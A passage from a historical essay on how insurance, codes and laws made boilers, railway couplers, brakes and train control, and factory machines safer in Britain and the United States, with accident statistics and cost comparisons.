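The early results look impressive. In 1869, Hartford had about 2,500 boilers under its care and reported slight damage to one. In January 1871, nine serious explosions killed 99 people in the United States, but none of the boilers was under Hartford's care. Mason told Parliament that no employee of a member of the Manchester association had ever died in a boiler explosion.

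But these boilers were not a fair sample. One witness told the select committee that the owners who paid for inspection or insurance were those who already looked after their boilers. Insurers also turned away the worst risks. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company knew of defective boilers that had kept running after his company refused them, sometimes with disastrous results. If such a boiler exploded, it counted as uninsured, so an insurer could improve its record by refusing bad boilers, even if it prevented no explosions.

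Insurers reached only a minority of British boilers. Henry Hiller of the same company estimated in 1870 that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's at least 100,000 boilers. Some clients would not stop production for an internal examination, so the insurer either cancelled the policy or settled for an external one. Inspection also did not prevent every failure. Of the 68 boilers and fittings in the 1913–14 report, 29 were under inspection when they failed.

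The best evidence that insurers helped is probably the list of dangerous defects they found, because owners had to repair them to stay insured. But most of those defects would not have caused an explosion soon. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports more than 2,000 explosions in the society's first decade, from 1880, and some 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, or roughly one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. If one boiler in six had a dangerous defect, as in January 1871, only about one in 80 of the defective boilers would have exploded in a given year, even if such defects caused every explosion.

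The government could do the same work where insurers did not. Most railway locomotives were uninsured, and their boilers had a very bad safety record. Fitch reports that explosions fell noticeably after a federal commission required railways to get its approval for how they designed, built and inspected boilers, though he had only a year or two of figures.

Boilers were much more dangerous in the United States than in Britain:

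| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 explosions, 259 killed | 36 explosions, 71 killed |
| 1887 (Britain: 1887–88) | 198 explosions, 652 killed or badly hurt | 61 explosions, 83 killed or injured |
| Explosions per boiler per year | About 1 in 500 (1880s) | About 1 in 2,000 (1895) |

The American figures for 1887 come from the handbook *Steam*, which warns that many explosions went unrecorded. According to Hansard, the British rate is an estimate that the president of the Board of Trade gave Parliament when he declined to promise compulsory inspection. He assumed that the country had between 150,000 and 200,000 boilers.

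Boiler explosions certainly killed far more people in the United States than in Britain around 1905. One explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in March 1905, more than died in boiler explosions in Britain in any year from 1882 to 1914. Writers often compare 14 British deaths in 1905 with several hundred American ones. The British figure is real, but it covers 1904–5 and was the lowest the Board of Trade had yet recorded; the next year's was 25. The American total is harder to confirm because it relies on private records.

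Britain made its boilers safer without a legal standard for how to build them. Boiler deaths there began falling around 1870, before the 1882 Act, even though the number of boilers was rising. Bartrip suggests several possible reasons, including stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries. Fitch thought Americans had more accidents because they were in a hurry and their industry was growing fast. A construction code was therefore not the only way to make boilers safer, though American boilers had more room for improvement.

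### From Hartford's standards to the boiler code

In 1879 Hartford began supervising the construction of boilers as well as inspecting finished ones, according to ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*. In 1888 the insurer drew up the Hartford Standards, which the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted a year later as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But a manufacturer could still sell a weaker boiler to anyone willing to buy it.

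On 20 March 1905, the Grover shoe factory in Brockton was using an old backup boiler while its newer one was shut down for maintenance. The old boiler exploded and shot up through the roof. The four-storey building collapsed, and burning coals and broken gas pipes set fire to the wreckage while workers were still trapped inside. Investigators found no criminal liability. They blamed a "hidden defect" in the boiler, which had passed an inspection only three months before (Thomson, 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*).

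Punishing the operator or inspecting more often would not obviously have solved a defect that nobody had seen, which left changing how makers built boilers. Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906, and in 1908 the state's five-man Board of Boiler Rules published its rules. Thomson credits ASME with setting up the board, but according to ASME's *Engineering History*, the state set it up.

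Other states wrote their own rules, including Ohio, where a boiler explosion at a tin-plate works in Canton killed at least 15 people in 1910. This was a nuisance for companies that sold boilers across the country, because a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, once described a boiler that had 22 stamps on it to satisfy the different authorities.

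Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a single code in 1911, according to ASME. John Stevens, who chaired the committee that wrote it, had served on the Massachusetts board. The other members included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer, but no one to represent the people who tended boilers.

Insurers had shaped what counted as a good boiler long before the law required one, and they helped to write the code, but they did less to make it compulsory. Massachusetts made it compulsory only after two explosions, and boiler makers then pressed for the same rules everywhere. British insurers had much the same financial reasons to want safe boilers, but they opposed compulsory inspection.

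ASME published its first Boiler Code, dated 1914, in 1915. It was mostly a design standard. It set a minimum distance between rows of rivets, for example, and limited the pressure in cast-iron boiler headers to 160 psi. It also defined the maximum allowable working pressure and set minimum capacities for relief valves. ASME could not force anyone to follow the code, but most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law.

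## Railway brakes, couplers and signals

In 1889, eleven weeks after a deadly collision, the British Parliament let a government department order safer brakes and signals on passenger railways. Four years later, the U.S. Congress required power brakes and automatic couplers after years of accidents that killed railway workers one or two at a time. In 2008, less than five weeks after a collision killed 25 people, Congress ordered American railways to install a system that stops trains automatically. Insurers appear to have had little influence on any of these laws.

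### The runaway train at Armagh

On 12 June 1889, a Sunday-school excursion train left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with fifteen carriages and vans. It stalled about 200 yards from the top of a steep climb. Elliott, the railway company clerk in charge, decided to split the train, take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten.

The train had a continuous brake, which the driver could apply to all the carriages by sucking air out of a pipe running the length of the train. The brake needed this vacuum to stay on, so when the crew disconnected the pipe, the rear ten vehicles were held only by a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones behind the wheels. The driver then let the front part roll back about a foot to get started. It bumped the rear part, which crushed the stones and began to roll down the hill.

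The slope was 1 in 75, so the carriages dropped about 32 metres over a mile and a half. Without friction, they would have reached √(2 × 9.8 × 32), or 25 metres per second (56 mph). The government inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, estimated that they were going about 40 mph when they hit the next passenger train, which had left Armagh 20 minutes after the excursion train. Staff had locked many of the excursion train's doors. About 80 people died and 260 were hurt, many of them children.

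Hutchinson put most of the blame on Elliott in his report, the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*. He took a similar train to the same hill and found that the hand brake alone could hold ten vehicles, even after a bump. He concluded that either the guard had not applied the brake fully or a passenger had moved the handle. He thought Elliott should have tested the brake and left the guard beside it, or waited for the next train to push his own over the top.

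But Hutchinson also concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision. In an automatic brake, the vacuum or compressed air holds the brakes off, so any break in the pipe applies them. With such a brake, the ten carriages would have stayed where they were despite the crew's mistakes.

Police arrested the driver, his fireman, an assistant guard and Elliott, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. The inquest jury returned a manslaughter verdict against six railway officials, according to *Cable News* in the same archive. Only Elliott stood trial. His first jury could not agree, a second acquitted him in October, and prosecutors dropped the other cases. No director was charged, although Hutchinson had told the same company in 1878, after two parts of a divided train collided, that an automatic brake would have prevented that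 accident.

### Twelve years of advice

The Board of Trade's inspectors had been recommending better brakes for years, but the Board could require safety equipment only when a company opened a new line. On 30 August 1877, it sent the railways a circular describing the kind of brake it wanted, which had to work by itself if a train broke apart, but many companies took little notice.

Francis Channing, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill in 1886 to make the Board's advice binding. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that for each mile a train ran, the companies spent 30 pence or more, of which injury compensation made up at most a halfpenny. That gave them little reason to buy new brakes. Prosecutors charged exhausted signalmen and drivers with manslaughter but never charged a director. Channing also repeated a saying attributed to the chairman of the London and North-Western Railway,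 that anyone who trusted his safety to an automatic brake must be mad.

Other companies had already fitted good brakes. Hansard records that by June 1889, 18 percent of rolling stock on English lines had no continuous brake and another 22 percent had one that fell short of the 1877 circular, so about 60 percent met the Board's conditions. Ireland was much further behind. In July, the minister confirmed in Hansard that the company that ran the Armagh train had no engine or carriage with a satisfactory brake. Only 23 of the company's 518 miles had block signalling, which keeps a second train out of a section of track until the first has left.

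Six days after the collision, the minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, said he would consider a bill if Hutchinson found that an automatic brake would have made a difference. The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, twelve years after the circular. It let the Board order any passenger railway to adopt block signalling, automatic continuous brakes, and interlocking of signals and points. Points are the movable rails at junctions, and interlocking them with the signals stops a signalman from clearing two trains onto conflicting routes.

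The brake rule was a performance standard with five conditions, such as acting instantly and applying itself if the connection failed. Lord Balfour told the House of Lords that the Board did not intend to prescribe a particular brake, and that several brakes in regular use already met all five conditions (Hansard, 22 August). Even so, the MP John Brunner argued that passengers and workers would be safer in the long run if officials let railway managers choose the equipment. The twelve years after the circular are fairly strong evidence against him, at least for the companies that had done nothing.

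Hicks Beach's first bill had also covered the couplings on goods wagons, so that workers would no longer have to step between wagons to join them. He dropped those clauses in July because of what he called "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard). One member blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies (Hansard, 2 August). Channing then proposed a cheaper rule, which would in practice have meant coupling wagons from the side with a pole. He withdrew it after Hicks Beach said his earlier pledges prevented him from accepting it (Hansard, 5 August). Parliament therefore protected passengers within eleven weeks of Armagh but left out the goods workers, whose deaths rarely made news. They had to wait for the *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act, 1900*, which let the Board make rules about dangerous railway work.

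### Couplers and brakes in the United States

An American brakeman on a freight train had two especially dangerous jobs. To join two cars, he stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. The Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains that he could lose a finger, a hand or his life through a moment's inattention. To slow the train, he climbed along the roofs of the cars and turned a brake wheel on each one, and he risked falling off or hitting an overhead obstruction.

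Inventors had solved both problems in principle by the 1870s. Eli Janney, a shop clerk in Virginia, patented a coupler in 1873 that worked like two hands with hooked fingers, which locked when the cars met. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake let the train's driver brake every car from the locomotive. Getting the air brake to work on long freight trains took longer. It failed in trials in 1886 and early 1887, but later that year Westinghouse stopped a 50-car train from 40 mph within 500 feet, according to American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin* (2025).

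Even then, most railways left their freight cars unchanged. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted Janney's coupler for its passenger cars in 1876 but kept link-and-pin couplers on its 13,697 freight cars, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (2006). By 1888, less than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers.

Railways were slow to adopt new couplers partly because they constantly exchanged freight cars with each other. A new coupler was of little use until the next car had a matching one, so every company waited for the others. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887, which made agreement harder. That year, an association of railway car managers chose Janney's type as its standard, and in 1888 the owners of his patent waived part of their rights, but the standard was only a recommendation. Railways also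 hesitated because new couplers were expensive, while employers' legal defences meant that an injured brakeman often cost the company nothing.

In 1889–90, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, published its first accident statistics. Coupling had killed 300 workers and injured more than 6,700 in 1888, according to the Oregon Rail Heritage Foundation, and the ICC attributed about a third of all railway accidents to it in its 1890 report. Aldrich thinks these figures helped the campaign for safer equipment. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer who had seen a brakeman lose two fingers in 1874, had been campaigning for years with stories of individual accidents. The ICC's totals made it much harder to treat each injury as one man's carelessness.

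*Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, a 1920s International Labour Office study of countries that still coupled by hand, pointed out that workers had to break safety rules every day, because following them strictly would have practically amounted to sabotage. Yet railways could answer that these rules already told men to be careful.

### What the 1893 Act required

The U.S. Congress's Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) became law in March 1893. From 1898, railways carrying goods or passengers between states had to use cars that coupled automatically on impact and that workers could uncouple without going between them. Each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without help from brakemen. The penalty was $100 for each violation.

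These were performance standards. Because cars from different companies had to fit together, Congress also added a design standard for the height of the drawbars, which connect the cars, and asked the railways' own association to set it.

The act also changed who paid for accidents. If a car or train that broke the new rules injured a worker, the act said he "shall not be deemed thereby to have assumed the risk thereby occasioned", even if he had known about the violation and stayed in the job. Seven years later, the man who complained about the hatchet racks in Massachusetts lost his case because he had known about the danger and stayed, and no such law covered him. But the clause helped only workers injured by illegal equipment, and employers kept their other defences. A railway that fitted the couplers and brakes kept all its old defences, which gave it another reason to comply.

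The railways missed the deadline. By mid-1898, only 68 percent of cars had safety couplers, and the law did not take full effect until 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* explains that companies could not take so many cars out of service because of hard economic times. A second act in 1903 required power brakes on at least half the cars in each train, and the ICC raised the share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

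### How much safer the work became

Aldrich gives yearly death rates for trainmen, the workers who rode and assembled trains. The row for other causes comes from subtracting coupling and braking deaths from the total:

| Deaths per thousand trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 | Change, 1889–1901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 | −55% |
| US, braking (falls and overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 | −38% |
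| US, other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 | +28% |
| US, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 | −14% |
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 | −21% |
| Britain, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 | −48% |

American deaths fell most in the two jobs that the new equipment changed. Deaths from other causes rose sharply after 1895, which is why the overall rate fell and then rose. If American coupling deaths had fallen only as fast as British ones, their 1901 rate would have been about 1.36 per thousand instead of 0.78. The difference is a rough estimate of how much the automatic coupler lowered the rate.

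Railways had their own reasons to buy air brakes and automatic couplers, which raised productivity as well as safety, so the fall in coupling deaths is not an estimate of what the law achieved. Aldrich dates the start of the equipment's spread on freight cars to 1888. Coupling deaths had fallen by 31 percent by 1895, almost three years before automatic couplers became compulsory. Some of that fall may still be due to the act, since a company buying new cars in 1894 knew what equipment it would need in 1898.

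The law probably mattered more for couplers than for brakes. A railway benefited from air brakes as soon as enough cars in a train had them, but it gained little from a coupler that did not match the one on the next car. The law solved that problem by giving all railways the same deadline. Fifteen years after Janney's patent, voluntary adoption had reached less than a tenth of freight cars. Over the next ten years, with the law in place for half of that time, the share rose to 68 percent. Railways would probably have adopted matching couplers eventually without Congress, but more brakemen would have lost their hands in the meantime.

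Britain's record complicates the case for the automatic coupler. Railwaymen there still coupled wagons by hand in 1901, yet their death rate from coupling was slightly lower than the American one. British inspectors thought the companies' rules gave enough protection, and in 1908 the chairman of an official committee doubted whether so few accidents justified the expense of new couplers. The comparison is rough because the rates count deaths per worker, not per coupling, and British wagons were much smaller. Still, it suggests that part of the American law's effect was to bring an exceptionally dangerous system down to a level of risk that Britain had reached with cheaper methods.

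### Two popular claims about coupling

The death rate for trainmen was only 24 percent lower in 1895 than in 1889, and even coupling deaths took twelve years to fall by 55 percent. American Heritage reports that casualties among trainmen dropped much faster, by 60 percent the year after the 1893 Act. The act cannot have caused that drop, because its first equipment rule, for handholds on cars, took effect only in July 1895.

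Coupling probably killed fewer railway workers than the MIT Sloan Management Review article on Leveson's work reports. The article gives about 16,000 killed and 170,000 disabled in seven years of the late nineteenth century, or nearly 2,300 deaths a year. At the 1889 rate of 1.73 deaths per thousand trainmen, that many deaths would require 1.3 million trainmen, but American railways then employed fewer than a million people in all jobs. Chest of Books' *Railway Accidents* reports that the ICC counted 281 employees killed while coupling and uncoupling in the year to June 1903, and 2,070 trainmen killed by all causes.

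The popular figure for coupling deaths is probably the total for all railway workers and all causes, wrongly attributed to coupling. Aldrich's death rate for all American railway workers was about 2.5 per thousand. With roughly 800,000 employees, that gives 2,000 deaths a year and 14,000 in seven years, which is close to the popular figure. The true number for coupling was probably between 2,000 and 3,000. Leveson's point about managers blaming workers does not depend on the larger number.

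### Positive train control

Couplers and brakes protected workers and passengers from some mistakes, but an engineer could still drive past a red signal. Since 1920, federal law had let the ICC require devices that stop a train automatically. Some lines had them, but on most of the network safety still depended on the engineer seeing and obeying the signal.

Positive train control (PTC) adds a computer to the locomotive. The computer tracks the train's position and speed, and receives the state of signals and switches by radio. It then calculates the train's stopping distance. For example, a train moving at 42 mph (18.8 metres per second) and slowing by 0.5 metres per second every second needs 18.8² ÷ (2 × 0.5), or about 350 metres. The computer warns the engineer as the train approaches the point where it must begin braking, and applies the brakes if the engineer does nothing.

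The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, began calling for this kind of automatic protection after a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. It kept PTC on its list of most wanted safety improvements from 1990. But like the British inspectors before 1889, it could only make recommendations.

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people, including the commuter train's engineer. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had sent his last text message 22 seconds before the crash. It named his texting as the probable cause and the lack of positive train control (PTC) as a contributing factor.

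In October 2008, after the Chatsworth collision, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued an emergency order restricting railway workers' use of phones on duty. On 16 October, President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous gases. Both houses had passed rail safety bills before the collision, so the disaster sped up an existing measure, as in 1889. The PTC rule was also a performance standard, which required systems to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones without permission, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

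The railways were far from ready by 2015. Locomotives from one company often run on another's track, so, as with couplers, every company's equipment had to work with everyone else's. The railways also needed radio frequencies and thousands of new antennas, and many commuter railways were short of money. In May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have prevented it. That October, Congress nevertheless extended the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. PTC was not working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of required track until December 2020, twelve years after Chatsworth.

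In 2010, the FRA estimated that PTC would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on how heavily it discounted future spending, and produce only $440 million to $674 million in safety benefits. The costs were about 20 times the safety benefits. Supporters hoped that PTC would also save fuel and let railways run more trains, but the railways disputed this.

The NTSB has counted more than 300 deaths over about 50 years in accidents that PTC could have prevented, or some six a year. At that rate, PTC would save about 120 lives in 20 years, at around $100 million per life before counting the injuries and damage it would also prevent. The FRA then valued a life saved at about $6 million. These figures may understate the benefit, because the NTSB does not investigate every accident and PTC might prevent a disaster worse than any in its records, but either factor would have to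 increase the benefit enormously for it to match the cost.

Automatic couplers were far better value than PTC. Lobbyists warned Congress that couplers and air brakes together would cost the railways $25 million to $30 million, or about $400 million in 2006 dollars. If the couplers prevented just over half of the 300 deaths a year, they would have saved about 1,650 lives in ten years, at roughly $240,000 each even with the cost of the air brakes included. Yet Congress took twenty years after Janney's patent to require safer couplers, and passed the PTC law less than five weeks after Chatsworth.

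## Factory machines and payment for every injury

Factory machines, like railway couplers, usually hurt workers one at a time. American states began ordering factory owners to put guards on their machines in 1877, but few states hired enough inspectors to enforce this. From about 1910, states also made employers pay a fixed sum for almost every injury at work, whoever was at fault, and large firms soon took much more interest in machine guards. Historians disagree about how much of the improvement in safety the payments caused.

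### Guarding laws without inspectors

Massachusetts passed the country's first factory act in 1877. It required guards on gears and on the belts and shafts that carried power to the machines, and it banned cleaning moving machinery. A history by the U.S. Department of Labor traces the act to British factory law and pressure from organised labour. MacLaury, in *The job safety law of 1970*, counts 13 states that required machine guards by 1890. The Department of Labor counts only 10 whose inspectors could order guards in 1897, perhaps because some states passed the rule without giving anyone the power to enforce it.

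Massachusetts at first left enforcement to its state detectives and appointed three factory inspectors only in 1879. Connecticut still had only one inspector in 1897. New York's inspectors complained in 1887 that they had to "pass silently by plenty of dangerous machinery" because they had no authority over it. In Wisconsin, owners could avoid further action by promising to fix a violation. States with strict laws also tended, according to MacLaury, to lose factories to states with lax ones, which gave legislators a reason to be lenient.

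Pennsylvania required owners to keep all machinery "properly guarded", a phrase that left much open to dispute. Eastman (1910), in *Work-Accidents and the Law*, quotes Florence Kelley, a former chief factory inspector of Illinois, who visited a Pennsylvania cork factory with a deputy inspector. They passed a boy with a bandaged hand working at the poorly guarded saw that had injured him. The deputy told Kelley that a specialist dealt with machinery. She searched for this specialist for a month and concluded that he had never existed.

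Even a well-enforced law of this kind would have applied only to the factory owner, so a toolmaker could legally go on selling lathes with unguarded gears.

### 526 deaths in one county

Crystal Eastman, a lawyer, went to Pittsburgh in 1907 to study industrial accidents. Pennsylvania had no reliable count of them. Its factory inspector listed 295 fatal accidents for the whole state in 1907, but Eastman found 260 deaths in and around the industrial plants of Allegheny County alone in the year to June 1907.

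She copied the coroner's record of every work death in the county that year onto cards, then visited the families to find out what had happened to them afterwards. There were 526 deaths, including 195 in steelmaking, 125 on the railways and 71 in mines.

Employers kept telling Eastman that 95 percent of accidents were due to the carelessness of the man who got hurt. To test this, she examined the 377 fatal accidents for which she had enough evidence. For each one, she noted everyone whose act or failure had contributed, according to any version of the story. She counted a worker's ignorance against him and a broken chain against the employer, even if neither could have done better.

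| Who contributed | Fatal accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or managers only | 113 | 30% |
| The dead man or fellow workers only | 105 | 28% |
| Both | 60 | 16% |
| Neither | 99 | 26% |

These accidents killed 410 people. The victim had some responsibility for 132 of the deaths, or 32 percent, and sole responsibility for 68. Eastman then examined what employers called carelessness. Of the 132 victims, 22 were new to the work, four had a physical weakness and eight were drunk. Another 13 were boys, including a fifteen-year-old who had fallen asleep in a wheelbarrow eight hours into a 13-hour night shift. That left 85 careless men, or 21 percent of those killed, and many of them had lost concentration in a hot, noisy and very fast workplace.

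The death of Alfred Hopkins suggests how a company could arrive at the 95 percent figure. He was fourteen, and his foreman regularly let him adjust the belt on a shaft. In October 1906, the belt caught him and carried him round the shaft. The company told Eastman that the shaft was more than eight feet above the floor, "so accident must have been due to carelessness".

In *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability* (1910), a speech on the website Speaking While Female, Eastman said that her study was meant to find facts to support a conviction that the law was unjust. She had no engineering training, and in *On Yearly Deaths in Pittsburgh* (1910), an extract from her book, she made no firm claim about how many accidents were preventable. Despite her views, her evidence was probably biased against the workers, because most witnesses at the inquests still worked for the company and the dead man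 was the safest person for them to blame. MacLaury overstates the employers' share when he writes that most of the accidents were their fault, since by Eastman's count employers and managers had some part in 46 percent.

She also found that accidents cost employers little. For the 139 married men whose wages and compensation she knew, employers paid the families an average of about $535, while the men had been earning about $786 a year. Eastman thought the law could directly require railings, guards and shorter hours, but she doubted that it could settle how often to inspect a chain or how fast to run a mill. For those decisions, she wanted every injury to carry a "uniform and unescapable penalty".

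### From a payment to a guard

Under workers' compensation, the woman who lost two fingers in the laundry mangle would get a set share of her wages for a set time, even if she had been careless or a workmate had started the machine. Germany introduced such a system in 1884, and Britain in 1897.

A New York bill in 1910 set the payment for a death in certain dangerous trades at four years' wages, up to $3,000. For the average married man in Eastman's figures, the payment would have risen from $535 to $3,000. Courts struck down the first compensation laws in New York, Maryland and Montana, according to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a chapter by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. Wisconsin's 1911 law survived, and most states had a compensation law by 1921.

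Employers supported compensation before unions did, because they wanted predictable costs and feared that courts would start awarding more to injured workers. Unions preferred to abolish the employers' three defences, and objected that compensation would pay for injuries without preventing them. MacLaury thinks the argument from Pittsburgh, that making employers pay for accidents would also prevent them, helped persuade the unions.

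Most employers bought insurance to cover the payments. An insurer might charge laundries $2 for every $100 of wages, so a laundry with a payroll of $50,000 would pay $1,000 a year. The insurer could adjust this premium in two ways. Under schedule rating, an inspector looked at the laundry's equipment and gave credits for safe machines or added charges for dangerous ones. A 5 percent credit for covering the gears would be worth $50 a year, enough to pay for ten of the $5 tin covers. Under experience rating, the premium rose or fell with the cost of the laundry's own past accidents.

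Owners now had a reason to ask machine makers for covered gears. Makers already knew how to build them. Eastman's book, published a year before Wisconsin's law, has photographs of an old lathe and a recent one whose gears are barely visible. Designing a guard into a model is usually cheaper than having each owner add one later. In time, many machines came with guards as standard, although the compensation laws placed no duty on machine makers.

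Small firms had much less reason to improve. Aldrich notes that they paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate. A small owner who bought guards therefore paid for them, while the insurer kept most of the savings. Insurers had some reason to charge this way, because a small firm's record is mostly luck. Suppose one laundry worker in a hundred suffers a serious injury each year. A laundry with ten workers will then have no serious injuries in about 90 percent of years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the risk doubles, the laundry will still have none in about 82 percent of years (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), so an insurer would struggle to notice the difference. At a company with 5,000 workers, the same change would raise the number of serious injuries from about 50 a year to about 100.

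### Whether the price made work safer

Under a 1908 federal law, injured railway workers still had to sue for compensation, but their employers' defences were sharply limited. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before the law and $2,000 after it. The death rate among railway employees fell steadily after 1910.

The steel industry had 44.1 injuries per million hours worked in 1910–13 and 11.7 in 1937–39, a fall of 73 percent. Someone working 3,000 hours a year would have been injured about once every seven or eight years at the earlier rate and about once every 28 years at the later one. Deaths fell by about two-thirds, from 0.40 to 0.13 per million hours, so the improvement was not just a change in which injuries companies recorded.

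Aldrich argues that the higher cost of accidents started the long decline, but that other changes helped. Workers changed jobs less often, so factories had fewer beginners, who were more likely to get hurt. Electricity improved the lighting and reduced the danger from belts and shafts like the one that killed Hopkins. A factory that switched to electric motors to save money would have become safer even without a compensation law.

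MacLaury takes nearly the opposite view of compensation, writing that it achieved least in prevention. In his account, premiums were already so low that a discount for a good safety record gave firms no real reason to invest heavily in safety. He gives more credit to the industrial commissions that Wisconsin and other states set up, which could write specific safety rules and update them without going back to the legislature. Unions also deserve some credit for mandates, since they supplied most of the political pressure for the factory acts.

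The disagreement is partly about different firms. MacLaury's argument fits a small laundry with a flat premium much better than a steel company whose accidents clearly affected what it paid. But the timing suggests that compensation was not the only cause, because U.S. Steel formed a safety committee in 1908, three years before Wisconsin's law. That spring, an inspector at one of its subsidiaries told Eastman that he had made 2,000 safety recommendations in seven months. Rising accident tolls and bad publicity seem to have led some of the largest firms to act first, and compensation probably gave others a reason to copy them.

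States adopted compensation in different years, which lets economists compare them. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell when compensation replaced negligence suits, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mining rose. One likely reason is that compensation reduced what a miner's family would lose if he was killed taking a risk to dig more coal, and owners could not easily supervise miners, who worked in separate rooms. A factory owner, by contrast, could cover a gear once and prevent injuries for years. Reported injuries are harder to interpret than deaths, because workers have more reason to report an injury when they will be paid for it.

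Requiring payment for injuries therefore seems to have worked best where the payer could change the machine cheaply. It did much less for workers in small firms and may have made things worse for coal miners.

### Heinrich's 88 percent

In 1931, H. W. Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, a textbook that went through four editions. He attributed 88 percent of accidents to people's unsafe acts, 10 percent to unsafe machines or conditions, and 2 percent to causes that nobody could prevent. Safety managers were still quoting the 88 percent figure 80 years later.

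Insurers classified accidents by machine because they needed to know how much to charge for hazards such as bare gears. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper for insurance statisticians, Heinrich gave the example of a worker who disobeys instructions by removing the guard from a lathe and gets hurt. Insurers would record an accident with the lathe's gears, but Heinrich wanted them to record the cause as "disregard of instruction".

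He had a point, since an engineer could not learn from a list of gear accidents why a guarded gear had hurt someone. But the engineer should also have asked why the worker removed the guard and why the lathe would run without it. An interlock could have kept the lathe from starting unguarded, whether or not the worker followed instructions.

The 88 percent came from 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records kept by factory owners. The original reports blamed workers in 73 percent of cases, and Heinrich moved another 15 percent into that category, according to ISHN's *Remove the baggage from behavior based safety*. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out that such records rarely contain good information about causes, and that attempts to find Heinrich's research have failed. Heinrich also allowed only one kind of cause per accident, so he could not blame both the worker and the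 machine.

Under that rule, the share of injuries blamed on workers could vary widely. Manuele cites a study of 91,773 injuries in Pennsylvania in 1953. Among the non-fatal injuries, 92 percent involved a hazardous condition and 93 percent involved an unsafe act, so at least 85 percent (92 + 93 − 100) involved both. Someone choosing a single cause for each injury could have blamed workers for less than a tenth of them or as many as 93 percent.

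Manuele argues that Heinrich's figure led companies to focus on workers when they should have been improving how the work was set up. Retraining someone or reposting the rules is easier for a manager than redesigning a job. Manuele prefers a rule associated with W. Edwards Deming, an expert on manufacturing quality, that 85 percent of problems lie in the system and only 15 percent with the worker. But this rule has much the same weakness, because it also splits the blame as if each problem had one cause.

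Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, asks whether Heinrich's critics have tried to understand why his ideas made sense to him, as they would for a worker who made a mistake. They may have made sense partly because large firms had already guarded many of their most obvious hazards by 1931, so a larger share of the remaining accidents involved what workers did. But his figure could not show whether changing the worker or the machine would prevent more injuries.

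### Who has to guard the machine

Manufacturing injuries fell from 24.2 per million hours in 1926 to 14.9 in 1939. They were down to 12.0 in 1960 but rose to 15.2 by 1970. Aldrich blames the rise on the economic expansion of the 1960s and says the higher rates put pressure on Congress to act. State enforcement was still weak. According to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a 1968 survey found that most states had more game wardens than safety inspectors.

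In January 1968, President Johnson told Congress that more than 14,000 workers died on the job each year, and asked for a federal safety law. Business groups helped defeat his bill, but then came to see some kind of law as inevitable. President Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970.

The 1970 Act let the federal government set and enforce safety standards, but it made employers responsible for meeting them. The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began largely by adopting existing industry and federal standards. Its general rule on machines requires guards to protect workers from hazards such as rotating parts. A company that buys a press with bare gears and sets someone to work at it breaks this rule. The rule doesn't apply to the firm that built the press, although an injured worker may be able to sue that firm under product liability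 law.

European Union law puts duties on the maker before a machine reaches a factory. Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which a 2023 regulation is due to replace in January 2027, a maker may not sell a machine in the EU unless the machine meets essential safety requirements. The maker must design dangers out as far as possible, guard against those that remain, and warn users about any that are left. It must also allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee.

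For gears like those on Heinrich's lathe, the directive requires either a fixed guard that workers can remove only with tools, or a movable guard with an interlock. The interlock must keep the gears from starting while the guard is open and stop them if someone opens the guard. Makers certify most machines themselves, so Europe's rules also depend on inspectors catching makers who cheat. Employers must separately choose suitable machines and keep them safe.

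## Cars and the federal safety standards of 1966

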